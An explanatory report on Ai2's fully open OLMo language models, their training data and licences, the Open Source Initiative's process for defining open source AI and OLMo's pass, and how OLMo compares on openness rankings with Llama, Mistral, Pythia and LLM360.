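# OLMo and the Debate over What Counts as Open Source AI

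## What did Ai2 release with OLMo, and under which licenses?

OLMo (Open Language Model) is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. Ai2 released the first OLMo models on February 1, 2024, along with the text used to train them, the code for training and testing them, and hundreds of copies saved at different points in training. Most language model developers, including many who call their models open, withhold some or all of this material. Later in 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open source software, named OLMo among the few systems that passed the checks for its new Open Source AI Definition. OLMo has since become a common example of full openness in the dispute over what "open source AI" should mean.

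### What a release can contain

A language model is a program that predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, divided into batches. After each batch, they adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to improve those predictions slightly. Model names usually include the number of weights, so a 7B model has about seven billion.

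When most people call a model open, they mean that its finished weights are available. Anyone who downloads the weights and the software needed to run them can use the model on their own machine and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. Such a model is called open-weight, regardless of what else the developer withholds.

Model weights do not include a record of how the model was trained, so a researcher who has only the weights can see that the model answers an exam question correctly but cannot look up whether the question and its answer were in the training text. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, the institute's James Landay granted that downloadable weights are progress but said, "That's not an open model. That's open distribution."

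Researchers can search the training data for an exam question, private details or copied passages. The training code shows what the developer did with the data, so another team can repeat the process or change one step and compare the results. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. Researchers can use them to find out when an ability first appears, or to restart training from the middle with different text. Training logs record measurements such as the model's error over time, which show where a run became unstable.

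Evaluation code lets outsiders recompute a developer's test scores, which depend on small details. Ai2 corrected the scores it first published for Meta's Llama models because a stray space before each answer had lowered them slightly.

Outside researchers have used these extra parts in projects that needed the training text as well as the model. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes work by Arb Research and several universities, which used the training data and checkpoints of a later model, Olmo 3, to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate apparent progress. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used OLMo models to study, among other things, whether a model's stated knowledge cutoff matches the information it uses.

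### The release of February 2024

*Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024), the paper for the first OLMo release, presented one 1B model and four variants of a 7B model. The variants differed in architecture, training settings and hardware. Ai2 trained on two computing clusters, one with AMD chips and one with 216 NVIDIA chips, to check that its code worked equally well on both. The two runs reached nearly identical scores.

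Ai2 trained every model on at least two trillion tokens, and the main 7B model on 2.46 trillion. It saved a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, or about every four billion tokens. The launch post, Ai2's *OLMo* (2024), reports more than 500 checkpoints for each base model. Outsiders can also use the published files to reconstruct the exact contents and order of the training batches, so they can identify the text used to train the model between two neighboring checkpoints.

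The release also included training logs, the code for evaluation and fine-tuning, and two versions of the 7B model that Ai2 had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

Ai2 was not the first to publish this much. Groeneveld and colleagues credited the earlier Pythia and BLOOM projects with releasing code, data and checkpoints, and noted that LLM360 had similar aims. They claimed that OLMo came closer to the abilities of well-known open-weight models. On eight standard tests of common sense and basic knowledge, the 7B model averaged 69.3, compared with 70.5 for Meta's Llama 2 and 63.0 for Pythia at about the same size.

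Ai2 gave mostly scientific reasons. The paper argues that researchers cannot properly study a model's biases and risks while its developer hides the details of its training. The launch post adds more specific questions, such as how a particular part of the training data affects performance or why training runs become unstable.

Nathan Lambert, a member of the OLMo team, argued on release day in the newsletter Interconnects (2024) that a finding about ChatGPT may hold only until OpenAI next changes the product, whereas OLMo stays as it is. Lambert also suggested that OLMo could inform policy. For example, Ai2 could add Books3, a collection of copyrighted books then at the center of several lawsuits, to its known training recipe, measure how much the model improved, and publish the measurement without publishing the model. Courts and legislators would then have some idea of what the books were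 worth to developers.

The training text is called Dolma. Ai2 first published it in August 2023, before releasing an OLMo model, and later revised it. Most of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages. The table compares, in billions of tokens, the first version as Ai2's *Dolma* page described it with the version in the OLMo paper.

| Source | First version (2023) | Version in the OLMo paper |
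|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 2,415 | 2,180 |
| C4 (a cleaned selection of web pages) | 175 | none listed |
| Computer code | 430 | 342 |
| Reddit | none listed | 80 |
| Academic papers | 57 | 57 |
| Project Gutenberg (books) | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Wikipedia | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Total | 3,084 | 2,668 |

The first version of Dolma contains three trillion tokens, and Ai2 trained the first OLMo models on a sample of about two trillion. To build Dolma, Ai2 filtered the raw text by language, quality and content and removed duplicates. It also published the software for these steps.

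### Apache 2.0 did not cover the data

Ai2 released OLMo's code, weights and checkpoints under Apache 2.0, an OSI-approved software license that lets anyone use, change and sell the licensed work under a few conditions, such as keeping the copyright notices. The data had separate terms, though all of OLMo is often mistakenly described as an Apache 2.0 release. The paper's introduction makes this mistake easy, since it mentions "exact datasets used, with a permissive license" shortly before it limits Apache 2.0 to code and weights. Lambert's post was clearer, listing Apache 2.0 for models and code and "the AI2 ImpACT license" for the dataset. It called the result close to open source, while noting that the term was in dispute.

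Ai2 wrote the ImpACT licenses itself. According to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks*, the institute meant them to reduce the risks of AI and promote transparency. Ai2 graded each dataset or model as low, medium or high risk and set the license terms by that grade, whereas a conventional license sets terms for a type of work, such as software or photographs. It graded Dolma as medium risk.

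Anyone could obtain Dolma on those terms after accepting the agreement and filling in a form with their name, organization, country, email address and intended use. Access was then automatic. Users could work with the data internally and build on it, but could not share the dataset itself with anyone else.

They could publish what they had made from it only if they bound their own users, through an enforceable agreement, to ImpACT's list of forbidden uses. Maginative's *Allen Institute Unveils Dolma, Largest Open Training Dataset for Large Language Models* reported that the list covered military applications, surveillance and disinformation. They also had to credit Ai2, state what they had changed, and publish a short "Derivative Impact Report" on what they had built and why. If someone broke the use restrictions and did not fix the violation within 30 days, Ai2 could announce that it had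 ended their license.

These terms also applied to models, because Ai2 counted any model trained on some or all of the data as a derivative. A university that trained its own model on Dolma could not simply have released it under Apache 2.0, because that license has no list of forbidden uses to pass on. Ai2 could release OLMo that way because, as the licensor, it was not bound by its own conditions. It had designed the ImpACT licenses for models as well as datasets and had planned to use them for the first time with OLMo, but it chose Apache 2.0 for the weights. Before OLMo appeared, The Decoder had already reported objections to calling Dolma open source under such conditions.

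On April 15, 2024, some ten weeks after the OLMo launch, Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY, a database license that permits any use with attribution. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) attributes the change to feedback from researchers, which persuaded Ai2 that their work needed a more flexible license. Ai2 had published Dolma as the training text for OLMo, but these researchers were using it to guess what closed models had trained on, to train multilingual models and to try out cheaper training methods. Ai2 had already released peS2o, the collection of academic papers inside Dolma, under ODC-BY.

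Under ODC-BY, people may copy, change and share Dolma, provided they say where it came from. They may put their own license on whatever they derive from it. Ai2 extended the new terms to everyone who had downloaded Dolma under the old ones. The OSI published its definition that October, six months after Ai2 removed the restrictions on sharing and use.

### What a database license leaves unsettled

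ODC-BY covers the rights in Dolma as a collection, meaning the selection and arrangement of the documents. Ai2 holds those rights and can license them, but it cannot license the copyright in the documents themselves, which belongs to the people who wrote them. On its dataset page, Ai2 tells users of Dolma that they are also bound by the licenses and terms of use of the original sources.

Those terms vary widely within the dataset. Wikipedia's license requires anyone who republishes an adapted version of its text to use the same or a compatible license. Many Project Gutenberg books are in the public domain, so anyone can copy them without permission. A newspaper article from Common Crawl may have no license for reuse. While ImpACT was still in force, hac541309, a user of the hosting site Hugging Face, asked in *Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc* whether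 Ai2 could put Wikipedia's text under its own terms, and raised a similar doubt about the Gutenberg books. ODC-BY eases the conflict because it adds so few conditions, but it doesn't change the underlying rights.

Clearing those rights one by one is impractical because the version of Dolma in the OLMo paper has about 4.4 billion documents. Whether a developer needs permission to train a model on copyrighted text is a further legal question that neither ImpACT nor ODC-BY could settle.

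### OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and the releases of 2026

The second generation, OLMo 2, came in 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B sizes. The largest was trained on up to six trillion tokens. Ai2 offers the data for all the training stages on its *Language models* page. By then there were more stages: a long pretraining stage, a shorter mid-training stage on selected text, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant.

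Ai2 released Olmo 3 on November 20, 2025, and called what it was publishing the "model flow". *Olmo 3* defines this as the whole life of a model: "every stage, checkpoint, dataset, and dependency" needed to create and change it. The idea is that someone who wants to adapt a model in depth, say by teaching it a specialist field, often has to step in well before the end of training. Olmo 3 comes in 7B and 32B sizes. It includes base models, "Think" models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and 7B models for chat and for experiments with reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward.

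Ai2 released the new pretraining data, Dolma 3, in two forms. *Dolma 3 Pool* contains more than nine trillion tokens and is licensed under ODC-BY. Ai2 pretrained the Olmo 3 models not on the pool itself but on a separately published mix of about six trillion tokens, in which it repeated the higher-quality material. According to DigitalOcean's guide to the release, the later stages used 100 billion tokens for mid-training and about 50 billion for learning to handle long documents.

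Ai2 published the post-training data, called Dolci, in separate sets, including mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks for reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3.1, announced weeks later on December 12, 2025, Ai2 resumed the reinforcement learning of the 32B Think model for another 21 days on 224 chips, making more passes over one of these sets. It released a 32B chat model at the same time. VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* reported that Olmo 3 has an Apache 2.0 license, like the earlier releases.

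Ai2 has kept releasing fully open models in 2026, though none larger than 32B. In March, Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) presented a 7B model that combines two kinds of network and trains on Olmo 3's data mix. The model matched Olmo 3's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. Ai2 could attribute this reduction to the new architecture because the data and most of the design stayed the same.

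The newest models date from November 30, 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes five small models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with 1,707 checkpoints and the training data and code. Ai2 built them for researchers with modest equipment. The smallest takes about a day to pretrain on a single eight-chip machine.

Many of the people who made the first OLMo have since left Ai2. GeekWire counted at least ten Ai2 employees who had moved to Microsoft by mid-2026, including Groeneveld and Hajishirzi. When the chief executive's departure became public in March, the chair of Ai2's board said that it was hard for a nonprofit to pay for very large open models. Ai2 says that its mission has not changed. In October it released new software for training models with up to trillions of parameters. *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes this software as one of the core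 systems behind the next generation of Olmo.

Ai2 has not yet released that next generation. It announced neither Olmo 4 nor new license terms between August and November 2026. The original Dolma was still under ODC-BY in July.

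## How did the OSI write its definition, and why did OLMo pass?

The OSI has maintained the Open Source Definition, a ten-point test for software licenses, since 1998. It requires a program to come with its source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program." For ordinary software, that form is the text programmers write. A language model has no obvious equivalent, because nobody writes its weights by hand. A developer who wants to change its behavior might need the weights, the training code, the training data or all of them. The OSI began a public discussion of this problem in 2022.

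According to its report on the process, the OSI first suggested to partner organizations in early 2023 that they draft a definition during 2024 and finish in 2025. The partners all thought this was too slow. They worried that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning in the meantime, and that EU regulators would write a definition without them.

Companies were already using the term loosely. Critics accused Meta and others of openwashing, or presenting a product as more open than it is. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), they objected because the companies released only selected components and their licenses restricted use. The label also had legal value in the EU, because the AI Act exempts open source AI from some obligations. The OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) recounts that lawmakers had struggled to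 define the systems they meant to exempt.

The OSI's board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It required the definition to have the support of people who build, deploy, use and are affected by AI, and to come with real examples of systems that met it. The last requirement ruled out a definition too strict for any existing model to meet.

### The votes on training data

The OSI hired the firm Do Big Good to run a "co-design" process, in which volunteers from many backgrounds help write the text. More than 50 people from nearly 30 countries took part. At workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa in late 2023, participants adapted the four freedoms of the free software movement to AI. Anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The final version kept this wording.

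It was harder to agree on which components people need in order to exercise those freedoms, and the discussion stalled on data. In February 2024 the OSI set up four workgroups, each of which examined one system. It chose the systems for their differences:

- Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, is an open science project with a permissive license.
- BLOOM is also an open science project, but its license restricts use.
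- Llama 2 is Meta's commercial model, with limited documentation and a restrictive license.
- OpenCV is an open source project with machine learning components, and it is not a generative model.

The groups started from the components listed in the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation scheme for grading releases. Members voted on whether a person needs each component to use, study, modify or share the system. Mer Joyce of Do Big Good then added up the votes from all four groups and sorted the components by how their totals compared with the average.

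Joyce's *Report on working group recommendations* (2024) classed a model's weights, its architecture and the code for training and running it as "required." Data preprocessing code, which cleans and filters the raw text, was "likely required." Training datasets were only "maybe required," along with usage documentation and the research paper. For draft 0.0.6, Joyce set the cutoff just above the "maybe" class because the vote totals dropped sharply there. The draft therefore required the code that processes the training data but not the data itself.

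In September 2024, Sam Johnston, a critic of the draft, posted a recount of the votes in the OSI forum thread *We heard you*. He found 28 votes for training datasets, where the OSI had reported 20. Fifteen of the 28 were for the freedom to study. Only the Llama 2 group had been able to cast negative votes, so its members had unknowingly cancelled votes from the other groups. Later in the thread, the OSI accepted Johnston's analysis and apologized.

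The OSI's report says that a recount without the negative votes gave the same results. Johnston disagreed, pointing out that training datasets now had more votes than the 25 for "training, validation and testing code," which the draft required. But Johnston's tally lists another 13 votes for "training code" as a separate item, which weakens the comparison.

The vote did not settle the question. Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in the Llama 2 group, had voted to require training data for studying and modifying a model. He saw the result as an even split and thought the OSI was entitled to make a political decision but should not present it as the group's consensus. Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, agreed that there had been no consensus and said the vote had only given the OSI a hypothesis to test.

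### The validation phase

The hypothesis was that a definition that did not require training datasets would still admit Pythia while keeping out Llama, Grok and Phi. Pythia was a hard case because the hosts of its training dataset, the Pile, had stopped distributing it after a copyright complaint. A strict rule on data could have excluded Pythia, which Maffulli considered an obvious example of open source AI.

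The OSI was therefore testing its draft on models whose results it thought it already knew. In the OSI's June *Members Newsletter* (2024), Maffulli reported that OLMo and Pythia had passed and Llama, Falcon, Grok and Mistral had failed, all as expected, and that the draft seemed to be working. OLMo's pass helped show that the draft gave sensible answers. It is weaker as independent evidence about OLMo, because the OSI might have changed the draft if OLMo had failed.

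Volunteers reviewed 13 systems, mostly in May 2024, using drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8. The checklist in the OSI's *version 0.0.8* requires eleven components: five descriptions of the training methods and data, four kinds of code, the model's architecture, and its weights. It lists training datasets as optional.

The table combines the OSI's published results with its list of reviewers.

| System | Reviewers' affiliations | Result |
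|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI (its developer), Samsung | Passed |
| OLMo | Google | Passed |
| Amber and CrystalCoder | LLM360 (their developer) | Passed |
| T5 | University of Tartu | Passed |
| BLOOM | BLOOM's governance group, University of Tartu | Would pass with another license |
| StarCoder2 | None listed | Would pass with another license |
| Falcon | Nutanix, LINAGORA | Would pass with another license |
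| Llama 2 | Meta (its developer), Polytechnic Institute of Paris, a consultant | Failed |
| Grok | Open Community Architects, a consultant | Failed |
| Phi-2 | Samsung | Failed |
| Mixtral | OpenInfra Foundation, LINAGORA, University of Oxford | Failed |

An open source license on the weights is not enough to meet the definition, as Mixtral's result shows. The French company Mistral released Mixtral's weights under Apache 2.0, the license that Ai2 chose for OLMo. Mixtral failed because Mistral had not released its data preprocessing code under an OSI-approved license, according to the OSI's *Open Source AI Definition* update of June 10, 2024. Maffulli also counted Mistral among the developers who did not share information about their data. Outsiders can fine-tune Mixtral, but they cannot find out how Mistral chose and filtered its training text. BLOOM's developers published far more about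 how they made their model, but restricted what people could do with the weights. The OSI does not recognize degrees of open source, so neither model qualifies.

The evidence behind these results is thin. Most volunteers could not finish their reviews because they could not find all the documents they needed. LLM360 certified its own models, and three of Pythia's four reviewers worked for its developer. OLMo's two reviewers, Amanda Casari and Abdoulaye Diack, were independent of Ai2, but they had nobody from the project to help them find documents. Joyce's *Initial Report on Definition Validation* (2024) says that the absence of developers from this round of reviews left "wide knowledge gaps."

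Casari and Diack published their feedback below that report. They found OLMo easier to trace than it might have been, because it was new and Ai2's blog posts and code repositories were mostly up to date, but no single page listed every component with its license. They also did not feel equipped to judge whether licenses for anything other than software met the OSI's standard, and asked its licensing committee for guidance. Six of the eleven required components, including the weights and all the descriptions of data, required that judgment.

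Joyce asked developers and other volunteers to fill in the blanks. When a forum member later asked for a final write-up, Joyce replied that the reviewers had not been able to get much further without the developers. In its report, the OSI still lists OLMo as having passed but does not say who resolved the questions Casari and Diack had left open.

The published results do not quite match the list of reviews either. StarCoder2 has a result but is not among the 13 systems on the list, while Arctic, OpenCV and Viking are listed but have no result. In June 2024 Maffulli put Falcon among the models that failed for lack of data information, but the final report says it would pass with a different license. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* calls the results "a learning moment" and says "they are not certifications of any kind."

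### What version 1.0 requires

Training data remained the most disputed part of the draft. On October 10 and 11, 2024, the OSI brought 18 experts from 15 countries to Paris, including people from Common Crawl, Creative Commons and Mozilla, to discuss the design, licensing and regulation of datasets for open source AI. The resulting white paper, published by Open Future (2025) and the OSI, recommends looking beyond fully open data to other arrangements, such as data trusts and cooperatives. The OSI released version 1.0 of the definition on October 28, 2024, without waiting for the white paper.

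The OSI's *version 1.0* keeps the four freedoms and sets out three things that a developer must provide.

**Data information** is a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system." The developer must describe all the data, including any that cannot be shared, and explain where it came from and how it was obtained, selected, labeled, processed and filtered. The developer must also list all publicly available data and all data that third parties can supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it. Draft 0.0.8 had offered similar details only as examples of what to include.

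**Code** means the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed the data. It must have an OSI-approved license.

**Parameters**, the weights and other settings, must be released under OSI-approved "terms." The OSI avoided the word "license" here because it is not yet clear whether copyright applies to weights.

The OSI's answers to common questions divide training data into four kinds and explain what the developer must do with each.

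| Kind of data | What it means | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
| Public | Anyone can inspect it while it remains available | Say in full where to get it |
| Obtainable | People can get it, possibly for a fee | Say in full where to get it |
| Unshareable | The developer cannot share it, for example because it contains personal information | Describe it in detail |

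The OSI allows training data that cannot be shared mainly so that open source AI can exist in fields such as medicine. A hospital could not publish the patient records behind a diagnostic model, but another hospital could use a detailed description of them to build a dataset with the same structure from its own records. The OSI also points out that some laws let developers train on material they may not redistribute.

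According to this explanation, developers must share open data, but the definition itself requires only that they describe their data and list where to get it. A developer who trained on open data but published only a description and links could arguably meet the definition as written.

### OLMo against the three requirements

OLMo clearly meets the code requirement. Ai2's *Open Language Model* page lists all of the code, including the code that produced the training data, under Apache 2.0. The weights have the same license, so they meet the requirement for parameters too. Ai2 also released intermediate checkpoints, which version 1.0 of the definition mentions only as an example of what a developer might include.

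For data information, Ai2 published Dolma itself as well as a description of it, so a skilled person can start from the same text instead of trying to assemble something similar. The terms on the documentation are a weaker point, because version 1.0 requires OSI-approved terms for the description of the data as well as for the code, and Casari and Diack had found some white papers with no copyright statement. The fine-tuned model is also less precisely documented than the base models. Maffulli noted that the page for OLMo 7B Instruct referred users to two further datasets, Tulu 2 and UltraFeedback, without saying which versions Ai2 had used.

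Dolma's license caused a separate argument in June 2024, in the OSI forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, started by juliaferraioli. Another participant, spotaws, argued that OLMo should fail because Dolma's license significantly restricted its use. Someone replied that Ai2 had since switched the license to ODC-BY. Given that correction, juliaferraioli thought OLMo would qualify even under a stricter rule that required the data, though Pythia would not. Someone else objected that Ai2 had not checked the license of every document in C4, a collection of web pages included in Dolma.

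Ai2 had changed the license before most of the reviews. Casari and Diack's feedback does not mention the change, which should not have affected the result because the checklist treated training datasets as optional. OLMo might also have passed version 1.0 under the old license, since the definition accepts data that people have to pay for and it would be odd to reject data they could get by filling in a form. The change made OLMo's pass much easier to defend, but the OSI's rules probably did not require it.

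Dolma is also not entirely open data in the OSI's sense, because ODC-BY does not cover the copyright in the web pages inside it. Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI* says that only some of Dolma is "totally clear" of legal questions about copyright and personal data. The OSI's 2025 report therefore overstated Dolma's openness when it gave OLMo as an example of models "trained entirely on open datasets." Under the OSI's categories, much of Dolma is public data, which version 1.0 of the definition also allows.

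None of the reviewers tested whether a skilled person could build an equivalent model. When a forum member asked about this, Maffulli explained that the reviewers checked only whether the listed components were available and assumed that these would be enough. The assumption is reasonable for OLMo because Ai2 released both the data and the code. It matters more for a model whose developer only describes the data.

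The OSI appears never to have retested OLMo against version 1.0 of its definition. It says it will review legal documents but not individual AI systems, just as it approves software licenses without inspecting each program that uses them. The 2024 result also predates OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, and it does not specify which version of the first generation was reviewed. In May 2024, the month of most of the reviews, Ai2's newsletter announced an updated 7B model trained on a new version of Dolma.

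Version 1.0 is still the current definition. In late 2026, two years after releasing it, the OSI held the first of a series of meetings about the definition's future, described in *Open Source AI Salons* (2026).

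## How does OLMo compare with Llama, Mistral, Pythia and LLM360 on openness rankings?

The OSI's definition is pass or fail, so it doesn't distinguish OLMo from Pythia, which both passed, or Llama 2 from Mixtral, which both failed. Openness ratings instead give partial credit for each part of a release. OLMo is at or near the top of two rankings that include it. Llama and Mistral rank much lower, mainly because their developers disclose little about training.

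### The Model Openness Framework sorts releases into classes

The Model Openness Framework places each release in one of three classes and does not rank the models within a class. The Generative AI Commons, a group at the Linux Foundation's LF AI & Data Foundation, developed the framework. According to *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026), the group meant it to counter openwashing. The framework lists 17 components of code, data and documentation and suggests open licenses for each. The OSI's workgroups took their list of components from it.

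- **Class III, Open Model,** is the lowest. It covers the final weights, the architecture and basic documentation.
- **Class II, Open Tooling,** adds the code for training, running and testing the model.
- **Class I, Open Science,** adds the training data, intermediate checkpoints and a research paper.

Each class includes the requirements of the class below it, so one missing component can keep a release in a lower class. OLMo, Pythia and LLM360's Amber all have the main components of Class I. Mistral Large 3 can be no higher than Class III because Mistral has not released its training code. Llama 4 does not meet even the Class III requirements because Meta's license for the weights is not open. These placements follow from the framework's rules and are not official ratings.

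### How OLMo gets 89 out of 100 from Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched its Openness Index on December 1, 2025. The index combines availability (how freely people can use a model) and transparency (how far they could recreate it or reuse its data and methods). Artificial Analysis grades each component from 0 to 3 and uses Olmo 3 as an example throughout its specification.

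| Component | What a grade of 3 requires | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Anyone can download them | 3 |
| License for weights | No meaningful limitations | 3 |
| Access to training data | The developer shares all of it | 3 |
| License for training data | No meaningful limitations | 1 |
| Description of methods | Full technical details | 3 |
| Training code | Code or a guide for the whole process, with commercial use allowed | 3 |
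| Total | 18 | 16 |

Artificial Analysis grades pretraining data and post-training data separately and averages the two, according to its *Openness Index Methodology*. Olmo 3 has the same grades for both. Artificial Analysis then converts the total to a scale of 0 to 100, so 16 out of 18 becomes 89.

Olmo 3 loses only two points, both because its data license requires attribution. The penalty is severe for such a mild condition, since Artificial Analysis gives Apache 2.0 full marks even though that license also requires people to keep copyright notices. Llama's license for weights gets a grade of 1, the same as Olmo 3's data license, even though Meta's terms also restrict commercial use.

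Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that no model had full marks at launch. The specification names no dataset with a license grade above 1. The highest score so far has been 89.

A developer can withhold some of its data and lose little in the rankings, as NVIDIA's Nemotron models show. Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67 at launch. By December 2026 a newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, had reached 83, one point behind OLMo on the underlying 18-point scale. It had full marks for weights and methods and matched OLMo's data license grade, but it lost that point because NVIDIA had shared only part of the data. To earn the grade for partial sharing of pretraining data, a developer must describe all the sources, including the withheld ones, and release more than a trillion tokens.

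On this index, an attribution requirement lowers a model's score twice as much as withholding part of the training text. A researcher who wants to search the text for exam questions would probably consider the missing documents more serious because, unlike an attribution requirement, they limit the search.

Ai2 announced in its December 2025 newsletter that Olmo 3 32B Think had ranked first on the new index. On the December 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, OLMo shares the top score of 89 with two other model families. Fourteen entries have that score: eight from Ai2, two versions of the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus, and four entries for K2-V2 and K2 Think V2. K2-V2 belongs to the LLM360 project, though the leaderboard credits it to the Institute of Foundation Models. Olmo 3 7B Think is listed first among the tied entries.

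Llama 4 earns 4 of the 6 points for availability, 3 because anyone can download the weights and 1 for the license. Meta discloses much less about training. In the specification, Llama 3.3 gets 1 point for describing its data and 2 for describing its methods. With its availability points, that makes 7 out of 18, or 39%, before any credit for training code.

Mistral does better on availability. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Large 3* page lists open weights under Apache 2.0, which meet the conditions for all 6 availability points, so the model should score at least 33 even with no points for transparency. Mistral has since launched Large 4 Preview. Another Mistral model, Magistral Small 1.2, gets 0 for access to pretraining data and 1 for post-training data, an average of half a point.

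Pythia and Amber are not among the 15 highest entries or the examples in the specification. Closed models such as OpenAI's o3 are at the bottom of the index with a score of 6, equivalent to one point out of 18.

Artificial Analysis does not assume that any particular openness score is best, and it accepts that some data may be suitable for training but not for publication. The OSI made a similar allowance for data that developers cannot share.

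### The European Open Source AI Index

The European index comes from academic work on language. Its founders, Mark Dingemanse and Andreas Liesenfeld, started the tracker Opening Up ChatGPT in July 2023 and developed its approach in a 2024 paper, *Rethinking open source generative AI*. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) argue that openness is a matter of degree and has several parts. They compare it to press freedom, which researchers also score by combining measures such as a country's laws and political conditions.

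The raters grade every model as open, partial or closed on each criterion and publish a note with their evidence. In the original tracker, an open grade was worth one point, a partial grade half a point and a closed grade nothing. There are now 12 criteria in three groups:

- **Availability** has five: the data and weights of the base model, the data and weights of the finished model that people use, and the training code.
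- **Documentation** has six: explanations of the code and architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet. A model card describes a model and its intended uses, and a datasheet does the same for a dataset.
- **Access** now has only one, the licenses. In 2025 it also included whether the model came as a software package and whether there was an unrestricted online service.

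Half of the criteria therefore concern documentation, so a developer can make up for a restrictive license by publishing thorough papers. Releasing weights under Apache 2.0 without documenting them earns little credit.

OLMo ranked first in the European Open Source AI Index on June 25, 2025, when the raters were assessing OLMo 2 32B. It ranked third in April 2026 and fourth on August 27, behind YuLan-Mini, Apertus and BLOOMZ. YuLan-Mini is a small model from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China. BLOOMZ is a version of BLOOM that its developers fine-tuned to follow instructions.

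YuLan-Mini and BLOOMZ both ranked below OLMo in 2025, so new competition does not fully explain the drop. The raters had since removed two criteria and replaced OLMo 2 with Olmo 3.1. Their April 2026 entry for OLMo is almost entirely favorable, and they praise the preprint for its "impressive detail". The evidence is weakest for the peer-reviewed paper, where they cite a 2025 conference paper and add, "More under review?" Ai2 released Olmo 3.1 in December 2025, so it may have lost ground simply because peer review takes time.

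The raters may also have been generous to OLMo on licensing. In its 2025 wording, the criterion is whether OSI-approved licenses cover the whole project, "including all data sources." The entry cites only the Apache 2.0 license on the model, not the ODC-BY license on the data. Artificial Analysis deducted two points from OLMo for that data license.

The table gives the latest positions of all five families, counted from the 123 entries the European Open Source AI Index listed on August 27, 2026. The Artificial Analysis scores for OLMo and K2-V2 date from December 2026, and the partial grades for Llama and Mistral follow from Artificial Analysis's 2025 specification.

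| Family | Artificial Analysis: version and result | European index: version and position |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Olmo 3.1 32B Think: 89 | Olmo-3.1-32B-Think: 4th |
| LLM360 | K2-V2: 89 | AmberSafe: 7th; K2-V2-Instruct: 13th; CrystalChat: 111th |
| Pythia | Not in the top 15 | Pythia-Chat-Base-7B: 8th |
| Llama | Llama 4: 4 of 6 for availability | Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct: 86th |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3: 6 of 6 for availability | Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512: 96th |

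Some of these positions are probably ties. Long stretches of the list run in reverse alphabetical order, which would be very unlikely unless the models had equal scores. Mistral Large 3 is in one such stretch of 12 models, from XVERSE in 90th place to BitNet in 101st. OLMo does not seem to be tied, because the alphabetical pattern breaks on both sides of it.

Amber ranks just below OLMo mainly because of gaps in its documentation. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Amber* entry, LLM360 released 360 checkpoints, and the data, code and weights are all under Apache 2.0. But the model card does not explain the model's uses or limitations, and the datasheet omits the data's purpose and legal status.

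Pythia's position in the European Open Source AI Index partly reflects another organization's work, because the index's Pythia entry rates a chat model that Together Computer built from EleutherAI's Pythia-6.9B. Together's model card has little detail, and the preprint describes EleutherAI's original model but not the fine-tuning that turned it into a chatbot. These gaps reveal little about the openness of the original Pythia suite, which is what "Pythia" usually refers to earlier in the debate.

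Llama 4 ranks above Mistral Large 3 despite its more restrictive license. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Llama 4* entry, people who want the weights must accept Meta's terms and provide a large amount of personal information. Meta describes the training data only as a mix of public data, licensed data and material from its own products, including public Facebook and Instagram posts. It has released code for running the model but not for training it. It did publish a satisfactory model card, which also describes the architecture.

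The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry records open weights and an Apache 2.0 license but almost nothing else. The raters found no information on the data, no training code and no paper. When Mistral released the model, Liesenfeld (2025) accused the company of openwashing for presenting an open-weight model as open source. He argued that outsiders cannot properly evaluate a model or test its legal compliance without documented data. He added that Mistral had recently signed an OSI letter supporting open data.

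The index also sorts models by performance, and the more open models rank lower. Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 are in the top class, "latest", while OLMo and Pythia are in "full" and Amber is in "limited".

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, another well-known rating, cannot be used to compare all these models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers 13 companies, including Meta and Mistral, but not Ai2, EleutherAI or LLM360.

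### Why the rankings and the OSI's test disagree

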